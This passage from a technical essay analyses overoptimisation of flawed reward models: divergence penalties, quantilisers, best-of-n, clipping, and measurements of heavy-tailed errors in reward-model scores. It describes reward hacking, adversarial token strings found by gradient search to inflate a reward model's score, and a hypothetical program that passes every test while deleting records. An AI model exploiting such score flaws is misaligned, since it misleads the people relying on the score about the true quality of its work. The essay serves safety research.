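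The chi-squared divergence χ², which is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference, has this steeper penalty. The Rényi divergence of order α depends on the average of L^α, so its penalty rises like L^(α−1). At order 2, the Rényi divergence equals log(1 + χ²). The strictest limit is a cap on L itself.

| What the chooser limits | How the cost rises with L | What the error must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
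| KL divergence | log L | Light tail |
| Rényi divergence of order α above 1 | L^(α−1) | Finite average of \|X\|^(α/(α−1)) |
| Chi-squared divergence | L | Finite variance |
| The ratio L itself | Infinite above the cap | Finite average of \|X\| |

If the error follows a power law with index a, a limit on Rényi divergence holds up only if its order is above a/(a − 1). That threshold is 1.5 for a = 3, 3 for a = 1.5, and 11 for a = 1.1. Below it, the construction that defeats a KL limit also defeats the Rényi limit, because it can raise the average error by any chosen amount while keeping the divergence arbitrarily small.

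### Chi-squared limits and finite variance

The guarantee for chi-squared takes two lines. The average of X under P is the average of L·X under Q, and L averages 1, so

E_P[X] − E_Q[X] = E_Q[(L − 1)·(X − E_Q[X])]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. Therefore

E_P[X] − E_Q[X] ≤ √(Var(X) · χ²(P‖Q))

The power law with index 3 has a variance of 0.75, so a chi-squared divergence of 1 can raise its average by at most 0.87. Raising the average by 15 takes almost no KL divergence but requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300. With index 1.5, the variance is infinite, and limiting the chi-squared divergence no longer limits the average error. For example, moving a probability of 1/100,000 onto errors above a million raises the average error by 30, with a chi-squared divergence of only 0.1.

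The argument never uses independence, and a version of it guarantees a gain in true value. Suppose the shop owner hires at random, but with each applicant's chance proportional to last year's sales. Then L is U divided by the average sales figure, and

E_P[V] − E_Q[V] = Cov(U, V) / E_Q[U] = ρ · SD(V) · √χ²

where ρ is the correlation between score and true value in the pool. If sales have a standard deviation of half their average, χ² is 0.25, and a correlation of 0.8 guarantees a gain of 0.4 standard deviations of skill. This holds for any error with finite variance, including one that depends on skill. No other way of hiring with the same chi-squared divergence achieves a higher average score.

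A larger budget weakens the guarantee, because keeping L linear in the score would make some probabilities negative. In general, if optimisation raises the average score by g standard deviations, then the average true value rises by at least

SD(V) · (ρ·g − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²))

The last term allows for the part of V that is uncorrelated with the score. For the top thousandth of options, χ² is 999, so with ρ = 0.8 that term alone is 19 standard deviations. A good correlation in the pool is therefore protective when optimisation is gentle, but gives almost no assurance when it is hard.

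Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan have studied penalties for systems that act over many steps. Kwa and colleagues report that the three showed in 2024 that a KL penalty on a system's choice of actions can be ineffective, and that they proposed penalising changes in its occupancy measure, which records how often it visits each state. Kwa and colleagues reply that a KL penalty on the occupancy measure also fails when error is heavy-tailed. In later work on correlated proxies, Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a chi-squared penalty on the occupancy measure.

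Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed chi-squared preference optimisation for language models. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes its penalty as a mixture of chi-squared and KL that reduces overoptimisation. By the paper's formula for this kind of mixture, log L + 2L at the optimum increases by 1 whenever the score increases by β, where L is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose β is 1 and an answer scores 10 points more than one whose probability stays the same. The mixed penalty makes the higher-scoring answer about 5 times as likely as before, whereas a KL penalty would make it 22,000 times as likely. For low scores the logarithm dominates, so no answer's probability falls to zero, though it can under a pure chi-squared penalty. Since the mixture is never smaller than chi-squared alone, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound applies to it as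 well.

Wu and colleagues prove theorems about how fast a model learns from preferences under many such penalties. They assume true rewards between 0 and 1, so the results don't address heavy tails. But their list includes three divergences that limit moves to rare outcomes less than KL does: total variation, Jensen–Shannon, and forward KL, which is KL with P and Q exchanged. Under each of them, moving a small probability m to any outcome, however rare, raises the divergence by at most a fixed multiple of m. An optimiser can then raise the average error without limit while the divergence approaches zero, even when the error is normally distributed.

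### Quantilisers

Capping the ratio L gives the strongest guarantee and the simplest proof. If L never exceeds 1/q, each option contributes at most 1/q times as much to the average of any non-negative quantity as it does under the reference, so the whole average is at most 1/q times as large.

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor used this inequality to design a decision procedure called a quantiliser. It ranks the options in a trusted distribution by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explains that a quantiliser with q = 0.1 therefore has at most ten times the expected cost of drawing from the trusted distribution directly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

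The trusted distribution might consist of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. Suppose a system is meant to reduce cancer deaths, and its score ignores deaths from other causes. Giving people another fatal disease would score well, but people almost never choose that action, so a quantiliser almost never does either. In the earlier example, the base model triggers a flaw once in a million answers. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, flawed answers made up 98% of the output once they scored 1.8. A quantiliser with q = 0.001 triggers the flaw at most once in a thousand answers, however high those answers score.

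The cap applies to the largest ratio rather than an average of the ratios because the largest ratio determines the worst case when the chooser knows only that the average cost under the reference is at most k. All of that cost might come from a single option, and in the worst case it is the option whose probability rose by the largest factor. If that option's ratio is L, the expected cost after optimisation can reach k·L. Taylor proved that the quantiliser achieves the highest expected score for a given cap.

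Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee for errors that can also be negative. If the average error under the reference is at most k, and no error is below −c, then

E_P[V] ≥ E_P[U] − k/q − c·(1 − q)/q

With k = 0, c = 1 and q = 0.1, the average score can overstate the true value by at most 9. Carey shows that without a lower limit on the error, every strategy except copying the reference can do arbitrarily badly. The average error might be close to zero only because enormous overestimates and underestimates cancel out, and selecting on the score removes the underestimates. The table above avoids this problem by using the average of |X|, which counts both as positive.

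Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with faulty scores. For example, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward when the real aim was to travel. The quantilisers were networks trained to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and Carey compared them with networks that imitated all of the demonstrations. In all three tasks, an ordinary reinforcement learner scored highly but did poorly at the real aim, and the quantilisers did better at that aim. With q = 0.01 the quantiliser also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball. Pinball was the only task for which the theory offered a guarantee. A network that imitates a sample of good demonstrations only approximates a quantiliser, and nothing in its training enforces the cap.

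The cap also weakens when decisions accumulate. A system that makes six decisions in a row with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilisers perform badly. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to multi-step decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy, so finding it is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

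Two practical objections remain. The first, raised in *Embedded Agency*, is that it is unclear where a trusted distribution would come from. Cohen and colleagues' results on imitation make this problem pressing, since a model of careful people still gives some probability to careless acts. The second is lost performance, because a cap limits rare good options as much as rare bad ones. With q = 0.001, a brilliant answer that the base model gives once in a million attempts can appear at most once in a thousand. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects methods that make a system optimise less strongly. It expects them to restrict planning and execution so uniformly that their benefits don't justify the lost performance, and it is more favourable to limiting how far ahead a system plans.

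A quantiliser is equivalent to threshold selection, so we can use the earlier results to find how much true value it delivers. For example, with a standard normal true value and an independent power-law error of index 3, the average true value peaks at 1.3 when q is 0.08 and falls as q shrinks further. The cap keeps the average error finite at every q, but making it too loose by choosing a very small q still loses most of the benefit.

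### Rényi limits

Zhang and colleagues study penalties between KL and a hard cap. They assume that scores are sub-Weibull, which means that for some positive θ and K

Pr(|U| ≥ x) ≤ 2·exp(−(x/K)^θ)

At θ = 2, the tail is at most as heavy as a normal one; at θ = 1, it is at most exponential; and below 1, it can be heavy. All moments are finite for every θ, so any Rényi order above 1 is enough by the rule in the table. Lognormal and power-law tails are too heavy for Zhang and colleagues' guarantees to cover.

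One of their examples shows why KL is inadequate even for these milder tails. Suppose n applicants have independent Weibull errors with θ = ½. With probability 1/log n, the owner hires the applicant with the largest error, and otherwise hires at random. Mutual information measures how strongly the choice depends on the errors, as the KL divergence between their joint distribution and the one they would have if the choice were independent of the errors. The table gives the mutual information, its Rényi counterpart of order 2, and how much the hired applicant's average error exceeds the pool's.

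| Applicants | KL information | Rényi information, order 2 | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 3.1 | 8.1 |
| 1 million | 0.74 | 8.6 | 15 |
| 1 billion | 0.81 | 14.7 | 22 |

The KL information stays below 1 nat, while the excess error grows without limit, roughly like log n. (For other values of θ below 1, the excess error grows like (log n)^(1/θ − 1).) The largest error is many times as big as a typical one, so choosing it occasionally is enough to produce this growth. The Rényi information also grows, so a limit on it would eventually rule this strategy out.

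Zhang and colleagues also derive the best response to a Rényi limit. Unless the limit is loose enough to allow only top-scoring options, the optimum multiplies the probability of an option with score U by a factor proportional to

(U − c)^(1/(α − 1))

for scores above a cut-off c, and gives all other options probability zero. A tighter limit lowers the cut-off. At order 2 the factor is linear, as in hiring in proportion to sales. As α increases, the exponent approaches zero and the factor becomes the same for every score above c, which makes the optimum a quantiliser. As α falls towards 1, the factor approaches the exponential tilting of a KL penalty.

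The method's robustness must come from the factor growing like a power of the score instead of exponentially. They attribute it to the truncation at c, but truncation removes low scores, and the danger comes from high ones.

How much true value does this optimum deliver? When V is standard normal and the error is independent of it, the identity used earlier for the hazard rate gives a short answer at order 2. The average of V·g(U) equals the average slope of g. For g(U) = U − c above the cut-off and zero below it, that slope averages Pr(U > c). Dividing by the average of g gives

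E_P[V] = 1 / E_Q[U − c | U > c]

so the average true value is the reciprocal of the average amount by which scores above the cut-off exceed it. With the power-law error of index 3, this peaks at 1.1, compared with 1.3 for the best quantiliser. The linear factor still favours the very highest scores, which are mostly due to error. As the chooser loosens the limit, c rises, the excess grows like c/2, and the true value returns to its starting level like 2/c.

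This matters for interpreting their Theorem 5.2, which they describe as preventing catastrophic Goodhart in the reward model. The theorem bounds the gain in average score:

E_P[U] − E_Q[U] ≤ C·(2^(1/θ)·(D + b)^(1/θ) + 2)

where D is the Rényi divergence of order α, C measures the scale of the scores, and b depends only on α and θ. At any fixed budget the average score is therefore finite, which a KL limit can't ensure. True value doesn't appear in the theorem, and a sequence of ever larger budgets can still raise the score without limit while the gain in true value disappears.

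The constants are also very large. At order 2 and θ = ½, the smallest b that the proof allows is 9.1, which makes the bound 335·C even at zero divergence, where the gain must be zero. For a Weibull error with θ = ½, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is tighter up to a divergence of about 15 nats. Beyond that, the theorem's bound is tighter because it grows like D², while the Cauchy–Schwarz bound grows exponentially in D.

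### Testing Rényi penalties on language models

Zhang and colleagues compared KL and Rényi penalties in the two experiments described earlier. In the experiment with scores raised to the power 6, 8 or 10, they trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B as the judge. They tried every whole-number Rényi order from 1 (KL) to 10, trained for up to 1,500 steps, and evaluated the model on 128 new prompts every 10 steps.

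Orders 2 to 10 avoided the collapse seen with the KL penalty. The judge's score typically rose and then levelled off, and gains in the training score still came with gains in the judge's score.

In the reward-model attack experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 5,000 prompts to attack Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They compared a KL penalty with Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, and used a separate reward model from OpenAssistant as the judge. Under KL, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail. Under both Rényi penalties, the attacked model's score and the judge's score rose together and then flattened, and order 4 reduced the upper tail more than order 2 did.

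These results are in the direction the theory predicts, but a stronger penalty might also explain them. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence between the same two distributions, so the Rényi runs were penalised more. A KL penalty with a larger β might have prevented some of the collapse too. A fair comparison would vary β for each order and compare the highest score from the judge that each could reach.

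The theorem can't explain the size of the effect. If the original scores have normal tails, raising them to the eighth power gives θ = ¼, and the bound permits a gain of about 12 million times the scale of the scores even when the model hasn't changed. In both experiments, the judge was another reward model rather than a person, and it may share some errors with the first.

Part of their evidence that the transformed scores had heavy tails concerns extremely low scores, whereas overoptimisation depends on extremely high ones. They report that for the eighth power the average of e^(−0.4·U) rose from 1.8 to 5.8 million, but the minus sign means that this average is large when some scores are extremely low. They also say that KL did worse in a further check with added Weibull noise, but the set-up they describe for that check includes only orders 2 to 10 and no KL run.

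### Does best-of-n avoid catastrophic Goodhart?

Best-of-n can make any option at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, because it multiplies the probability of an option at rank u (from 0 to 1) by n·u^(n−1). Every Rényi divergence from the base model is therefore at most log n. The average harm is also at most n times the base model's, even if the worst options have the largest errors. This guarantee is useful for n = 10 but weak for n = 60,000.

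Zhang and colleagues show in Theorem 5.3 that under sub-Weibull tails the average score of best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), and they remark that best-of-n therefore avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. This is right if "severe" means an unbounded score at a fixed divergence, but wrong in the sense used by Kwa and colleagues, where the score grows without limit and true value returns to its starting level.

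Because n·u^(n−1) increases with rank, best-of-n is equivalent to choosing a fraction q at random and then picking an option at random from the top q. Its average true value is a weighted average of what threshold selection achieves at those fractions, which become smaller as n grows. If the error is subexponential and independent of a light-tailed true value, the average true value under threshold selection returns to the pool's average as the fraction shrinks, so the average under best-of-n does too.

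Both theorems apply to a Weibull error with θ = ½. If the true value is standard normal, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options has an average score of about 58 and an average true value of about 0.08. For the highest-scoring of a million, the averages are about 209 and 0.04. The slow growth in score matches Zhang and colleagues' theorem, and the fall in true value matches Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

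Their own method of making tails heavier shows that a bound on the score can't determine the true value achieved. Raising the size of every score to the eighth power preserves the ranking, so best-of-n picks the same answers and achieves the same true value. But for scores with normal tails, the bound changes from roughly √(log n) to (log n)⁴.

### Clipping and rescaling

Engineers can also change the score instead of the penalty. Any rescaling that preserves the ranking, such as taking logarithms, has no effect on thresholds, quantilisers or best-of-n, but it does change the optimum under a KL penalty, which depends on the size of the scores. If positive scores follow a power law with index 3, their logarithms are exponential with rate 3, and the penalised optimum exists whenever β is above ⅓. That optimum multiplies each option's probability by a factor proportional to U^(1/β). A Rényi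 limit produces the same kind of power-law reweighting, so taking logarithms can achieve much of what a new divergence would.

Clipping scores at a cap makes best-of-n amount to quantilisation once n is large enough for several options to reach the cap, because those options tie and one is chosen at random. Suppose true value is standard normal, the error follows the power law with index 3, and the cap is set at the score that 8% of options exceed. The option chosen from a million then has an average true value of 1.3, compared with about 0.04 without clipping. Drawing more options doesn't lower this average, because the choice is still random among the top 8%.

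All of this assumes that the extreme scores are mostly error. Kwa and colleagues' example of a share-trading program shows what happens when they are real. Suppose a strategy earns 1 unit on most days but loses 5,000 units on one day in a thousand. It loses 4 units a day on average. If engineers clip each day's reward to between −10 and 10, the average reward becomes 0.99, and the program learns to choose this strategy over one that safely earns 0.9. Clipping has created an error of 4,990 units on exactly the worst days, so the error now depends on true value and hides the largest losses. Clipping only the gains would keep those losses visible, but the program would then treat all gains above the limit as equal.

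## How heavy are the tails of real errors?

Which safeguard an engineer should choose depends on how heavy the error's tail is.

The tail index can determine how many candidates to draw. *Whether or Where?* calculates the best number for a pool in which half the answers are right, a right answer is worth one unit more than a wrong one, and the error follows a Student t-distribution. The best number of draws is 5 when the tail index a is 1, 11 when it is 3, and 22 to 24 when it is 5. Tripling the error's scale hardly changes these numbers, because a high score is the strongest evidence of a right answer at about √a times the error's scale, and the share of errors beyond that point depends only on a.

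### Estimating a tail from a sample

A quantile plot compares a sample with a reference distribution. The analyst sorts N values and plots the i-th largest against the level that the reference distribution exceeds with probability i/N. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points lie on a straight line. When the reference is an exponential with rate 1, that level is log(N/i), and the slope at each point is the reciprocal of the sample's hazard rate. The plot keeps steepening if the tail is heavier than exponential and flattens if it is lighter.

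The Hill estimator gives a numerical estimate of how heavy a tail is. If X follows a power law with index a above some level u, then log(X/u) is exponential with rate a among the values above u, so its average is 1/a. To estimate this average, the analyst takes the k largest values in the sample, divides each by the (k+1)th largest, and averages the logarithms of the ratios. For an exact power law, the standard error is the estimate divided by √k.

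Choosing k is difficult, so analysts usually plot the estimate against k and look for a range where it stays level. The table gives the estimates that an extremely large sample would produce.

| Distribution | Using the top 10% | Using the top 1% | Using the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Power law, index 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
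| The same power law with 10 added to every value | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

At the top 10%, the estimates for the exponential and the power law are almost the same. They differ clearly only further out, where the light-tailed estimates keep falling towards zero and the power law's stays at ⅓. The estimates also depend on where zero is set, as the last row shows. Adding 10 to every score changes no ranking and no tail index, yet at the top 1% the power law now gives the same estimate as the normal. This is a problem for reward models, because people's preferences determine only the differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary.

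No method can detect events that are missing from the sample. An event of probability p is absent from N independent draws with probability (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−Np). A sample of 16,000 misses a one-in-10,000 event 20% of the time and a one-in-a-million event 98% of the time. If an event never appears in N draws, an analyst can conclude with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 3/N.

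Claims about rarer events assume that the tail keeps its shape, and a rare fault can break that assumption. *Whether or Where?* proves that if a power-law error replaces a normal error in a small fraction π of cases, the average result of best-of-n eventually returns to the pool's average as n grows, however small π is. Yet the replacement changes the average result by at most nπ times the range of true values. With π at one in a million and n = 100, that is 0.01% of the range, which is far too small for any experiment to detect. So even if the average result rises all the way to n = 100, we can't be sure that it will keep rising.

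The same bound is reassuring for anyone who selects gently. If an engineer has checked a million options and draws only a hundred, the draw will very rarely include a fault too rare to have appeared in the check, a protection that a KL penalty does not give.

### Disagreements between scientists

Scientists often measure the same quantity many times, which makes it possible to study their errors without knowing the true values. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, nuclear physics, particle physics and comparisons between laboratories. For every pair of measurements x₁ and x₂ of the same quantity, Bailey divided the difference by the combined uncertainty that the researchers had reported:

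z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

If errors were normal and the reported uncertainties u₁ and u₂ were correct, z would exceed 5 about six times in ten million.

| Field | Chance that z exceeds 5 | Chance that z exceeds 10 | Tail index implied by the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory comparisons | 0.12 | 0.042 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.033 | 0.009 | 1.9 |
| Particle physics | 0.024 | 0.004 | 2.6 |
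| Medicine | 0.020 | 0.003 | 2.7 |
| Normal errors | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻²³ | none |

The last column is a rough estimate of the tail index a, calculated from the other two. Under a power law, doubling the level divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^a, so the ratio of the two chances gives a. Bailey instead fitted whole distributions of many shapes, and Student t-distributions with about 2 to 3 degrees of freedom fitted best by far. An index below 2 would mean infinite variance, and then even a chi-squared limit would guarantee nothing.

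Careful measurements also have heavy tails. When national laboratories compared their measurements of important physical standards, 6% of the disagreements exceeded 5 standard deviations. The figure was only 0.7% for the properties of stable particles, which are easier to measure than those of other particles.

The heaviest tail comes from the laboratory comparisons, where the participants knew neither the expected value nor one another's results. Physicists and medical researchers usually know what earlier studies found, and this can influence what they report. That may be partly why the tails of their errors look lighter, although the laboratories also differed in kind and covered a very wide range of subjects.

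Bailey attributes most large disagreements to unexpected systematic effects. At LEP, a particle collider, physicists took years to discover that stray currents from nearby electric trains were flowing through the vacuum pipe and altering the machine's magnetic field, which affected measurements of the Z boson's mass. Researchers look for such effects by changing the time, the place and the instruments, but they can never change everything at once. They have difficulty noticing small effects and can miss a large one by chance.

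One complication in applying this to someone who selects on a measurement is that z has the reported uncertainty in its denominator. Suppose a laboratory takes three readings with normal errors and estimates its uncertainty from their scatter. The error of its average, divided by that uncertainty, then follows a Student t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. The tail is heavy because the three readings sometimes happen to agree closely, which makes the estimated uncertainty far too small. Someone who ranks options by the number of standard errors would face this heavy tail, but someone who ranks them by the raw measurement would face only a normal error. This can't explain the medical results, however, because the typical patient group had about 100 members.

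Two medical trials of the same treatment may enrol different kinds of patients, so some of the disagreement between their results may be a real difference in effect rather than error. Also, z leaves out the sign of the difference, so we can't use it to tell whether overestimates have as heavy a tail as underestimates. This matters because selection is sensitive mainly to overestimates.

Even so, the medical figures would change the outlook for the official in Neyman's essay, who ranks two thousand health interventions by their trial results. If two trials have equal uncertainties, z exceeds 5 when their results differ by more than 7 times the uncertainty of either one. With tails this heavy, a difference of that size usually comes from one bad trial. A 2% rate of such disagreements therefore implies that up to 1% of trials are wrong by that much. About half of these errors would be in the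 favourable direction, which makes up to ten among two thousand trials. The best intervention in Neyman's example has a true quality of about 3.4, so these ten would take most of the top places.

### Cost overruns

Project budgets produce errors of the same kind. If a manager ranks proposals by estimated benefit minus estimated cost, a cost overrun means the estimate erred in the proposal's favour. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) report in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* that overruns in IT projects follow a power law.

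Data on overruns cover only approved projects. Managers tend to approve proposals with underestimated costs, so the optimiser's curse inflates the overruns in such data, but it can't create a heavy tail. If managers approve a fraction q of all proposals, an overrun of any given size is at most 1/q times as frequent among approved projects as among all proposals. Multiplying the frequencies in a light tail by a constant leaves it light, so a power law among approved projects implies a heavy tail among all proposals too.

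The exact shape is harder to establish, because a lognormal can look very much like a power law over a limited range. The difference affects the choice of safeguard, since a lognormal always has finite variance and a power law may not.

### Two reward models in 2024

Kwa and colleagues studied two reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a public test. The models were Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had the language model Llama 7B-chat continue from five random tokens to produce 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, and scored these with Starling.

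The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal. So did Starling's scores on the texts by Llama, apart from a skew towards low values. The scores flattened at the top of an exponential quantile plot, and the Hill estimate did not stabilise. Both results suggest a light tail.

It is unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens have a heavy tail. They were skewed slightly towards high values, their tail was heavier than a normal one, and the exponential plot had an outlier. The Hill estimate was near 0.20 over part of its range, which would correspond to a power law with index 5. But a normal sample centred on zero gives the same estimate when the analyst uses about the top 4% of values, so the estimate does not distinguish a heavy tail from a light one. Kwa and colleagues judged it compatible with a light tail. They also gave more weight to the scores on text written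 by Llama, because engineers optimise a language model rather than a source of random tokens.

Sampling explores the far tail inefficiently, so they also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. They ran 1,000 steps of Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which improves a string by repeatedly replacing tokens. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340.

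Such a string is useless to an optimiser with a KL penalty. If a model produced it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama, its average score would rise by only 0.0257, while its KL divergence from Llama would be 13.35 nats. Threshold selection with the same divergence would keep the top 1 in 630,000 texts and raise the average score by about 4.9 standard deviations if scores are normal. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the string would have to score about 134 points above ordinary answers for producing it 1% of the time to increase the penalised objective.

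(The paper prints two signs incorrectly. It writes the gain as 1% of 2.2377 − 0.3329, but the stated result of 0.0257 requires an average score of −0.3329, so the two numbers should be added. Its formula for the divergence gives 13.35 nats only with +1339.70 in place of −1339.70.)

The search is weaker evidence than it looks. A log-probability of −1,340 over 133 tokens is about −10 nats per token, and picking every token at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000 would give −10.4. The search maximised the score without regard to probability, and it found a string almost as improbable as random tokens. A penalised optimiser would balance score against probability. At β = 0.1, a string with a log-probability of −50 would be worth exploiting if it scored 5 points above ordinary answers. Many strings may also trigger the same flaw, in which case the probability of triggering it is far higher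 than the probability of any one string.

Kwa and colleagues also scored texts unlike those that engineers select from. Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, whereas their 16,000 texts were generated without prompts by one language model. If a flaw appears in fewer than about one text in 5,000, a sample of that size could plausibly contain no example of it.

Later researchers have sometimes cited the paper for the opposite of what it found. Zhang and colleagues cite it as an example of heavy-tailed reward-model scores, although its measurements mostly pointed to light tails. In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues had to make the tails heavy artificially.

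### What a light-tailed score implies about the error

Kwa and colleagues measured scores, but the theory concerns errors. They regard a light-tailed score as a strong indication of a light-tailed error.

If error and true value are independent, the inference is sound. Choose a number c such that V is above −c at least half the time. Whenever X exceeds t + c and V is above −c, the score exceeds t, so

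Pr(U > t) ≥ ½ · Pr(X > t + c)

A heavy-tailed error would therefore make the score heavy-tailed as well.

Without independence, the inference needs a condition on V. Since X = U − V, an error above x requires either a score above x/2 or a true value below −x/2, which gives

Pr(X > x) ≤ Pr(U > x/2) + Pr(V < −x/2)

If very good scores and very bad true values both become rare at least exponentially fast, so do large errors. When the score is light-tailed, the error can be heavy-tailed only if some options are extraordinarily bad and the score fails to reflect it. For example, a reward model might give an ordinary score to a program that passes every test and then deletes a company's records. Measuring the scores more carefully would never reveal this error, because the program's score is not unusual.

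Even when a score is light-tailed, its errors can also depend on the true values. In the earlier example of the noisy band, every error was normal or zero, yet strict selection produced a shortlist of bad applicants. Detecting that kind of failure requires comparing scores with true values near the top of the ranking.

### Checking the top of the ranking

*Whether or Where?* turns this comparison into a test. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at rank u, where u is the fraction of answers to the same prompt that score lower. Since best-of-n picks rank u with density n·u^(n−1), its average true value is

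∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

The curve Q therefore determines the result for every n. If Q never falls, drawing more answers never hurts. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the result of best-of-n does too, and the engineer can stop at the first n where another draw brings no gain. As n grows, the result depends on an ever smaller part of the curve. At n = 64, about half of selected answers come from above the 99th percentile.

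The proposed statistic, tail excess, is the average true value of the top-ranked answers minus that of all answers. If it is negative, a random choice among the top-ranked answers is worse on average than a random choice among all of them. Tail excess uses only the ranks of the scores, so adding a constant to the scores or stretching them doesn't change it, though either can change the Hill estimate.

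In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition-level mathematics problems and 1,319 easier ones, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received both question and answer, none showed a statistically significant decline in accuracy by n = 256. The clearest failure came when Tulu-3 8B scored answers to the harder problems without the questions. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. There was no significant decline when a placeholder replaced the question but the usual chat format was kept, so the missing question doesn't fully explain the failure, and the unfamiliar format probably contributed.

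A second experiment used PPE, a public collection with 32 answers to each prompt from four language models. Thirteen reward models scored the answers on five tasks, giving 65 combinations of reward model and task. Tail excess, measured on the top four of each 32 answers, was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Best n, up to 32 | Accuracy lost between the best n and n = 32 |
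|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2 | 4.3 points |

Where the best n is 1, a random answer does better than any larger n tested. Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall.

The Starling model in this table had scores on ordinary text that looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Here it ranked a right program above a wrong one only 39% of the time. Selection therefore failed because the model generally scored wrong programs higher, even without extreme errors. Its scores on programs might have a different tail, since the two studies used different texts, but an engineer who relied on the earlier measurement would have had no warning of this failure.

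Compared with other wrong programs, those at the top of the ranking were about 13% longer, more likely to be valid code, and more likely to include a description of what the function did. They were less likely to include examples or checks. These correlations don't show which features the reward models responded to.

The results also depended on which language model wrote the programs. For Eurus, tail excess was +13 points on programs by Llama-3-8B and −13 points on those by Claude 3 Haiku. The tail of the error depends on both the reward model and the reference distribution, so a measurement made with one language model may not hold for another.

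### Does the test predict where selection fails?

The researchers split the prompts for each combination in half. They used one half to calculate tail excess and choose a limit on n, and the other to check whether the limit improved accuracy. The limit clearly helped in nine of the 130 trials.

Each warning sign's score is the chance that it was worse in a trial where the limit helped than in a trial where it didn't. A useless predictor would score 0.5. Tail excess scored 0.983, but ranking accuracy, which is how often a reward model puts a right answer above a wrong one, scored 0.972. With so few failures, the difference could easily be due to chance. In this collection, the reward models that failed on the answers they scored highest also ranked answers poorly overall.

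That need not always be true. In one of the paper's simulations, normally distributed errors were largest for the worst options, and the score had a correlation of 0.8 with true value. It ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time, yet the true value peaked at n = 32 and had fallen by 0.6 standard deviations by n = 512.

A third predictor used only the spread of the highest scores, not which answers were right. It scored 0.355, worse than guessing, which suggests that the shape of a reward model's scores is not enough to judge it by. A related method, Best-of-Tails (Hsu and colleagues, 2026), uses a Hill estimate of normalised reward scores to decide how cautiously to select. *Whether or Where?* notes that such methods have the advantage of not needing labelled answers, but it could not test this one because the collection lacked the normalised scores.

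Limiting n when tail excess was negative raised average accuracy by 0.9 points across all 65 combinations and by 9.2 points in the six bad ones. A simpler safeguard, which favours high-ranked answers without always picking the top one, raised it by 0.7 and 9.2 points.

These experiments come closer than the 2024 measurements to what engineers need to know, but they don't show how heavy the tails are. The researchers considered 32 answers per prompt too few for estimating the hazard rate of real errors, and they say nothing about larger n. They suggest using a larger sample from a task with right and wrong answers. Every wrong answer in such a task has the same true value, so the scores of wrong answers differ only because of error. Plotting the logarithm of the tail function of these scores would show whether the error's hazard rate rises, levels off or falls. The test needs answers that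 someone can mark as right or wrong, and the answers in the PPE collection came from language models released in 2024.

### Does an unavoidable gap mean a heavy tail?

Maier and colleagues argue that training can never make a model fully match its developer's intention. Even with a perfect objective, three errors remain: the network can't represent every possible function, the training data are finite, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best solution. For example, a vision model whose training images show insects mainly on leaves may fail to recognise them elsewhere.

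The objective isn't perfect either. People's preferences are vague, depend on context and often contradict each other, so nobody can write them down completely. Learning a reward model from human judgements doesn't solve this, because the model's training is also imperfect.

This is a good argument that the error X is not zero, but it implies little about the tail. An unavoidable error could still be tiny and normally distributed, and if it is also independent of true value, hard selection still works. The three training errors are measured as losses in average performance, which can be small or large whatever the shape of the tail.

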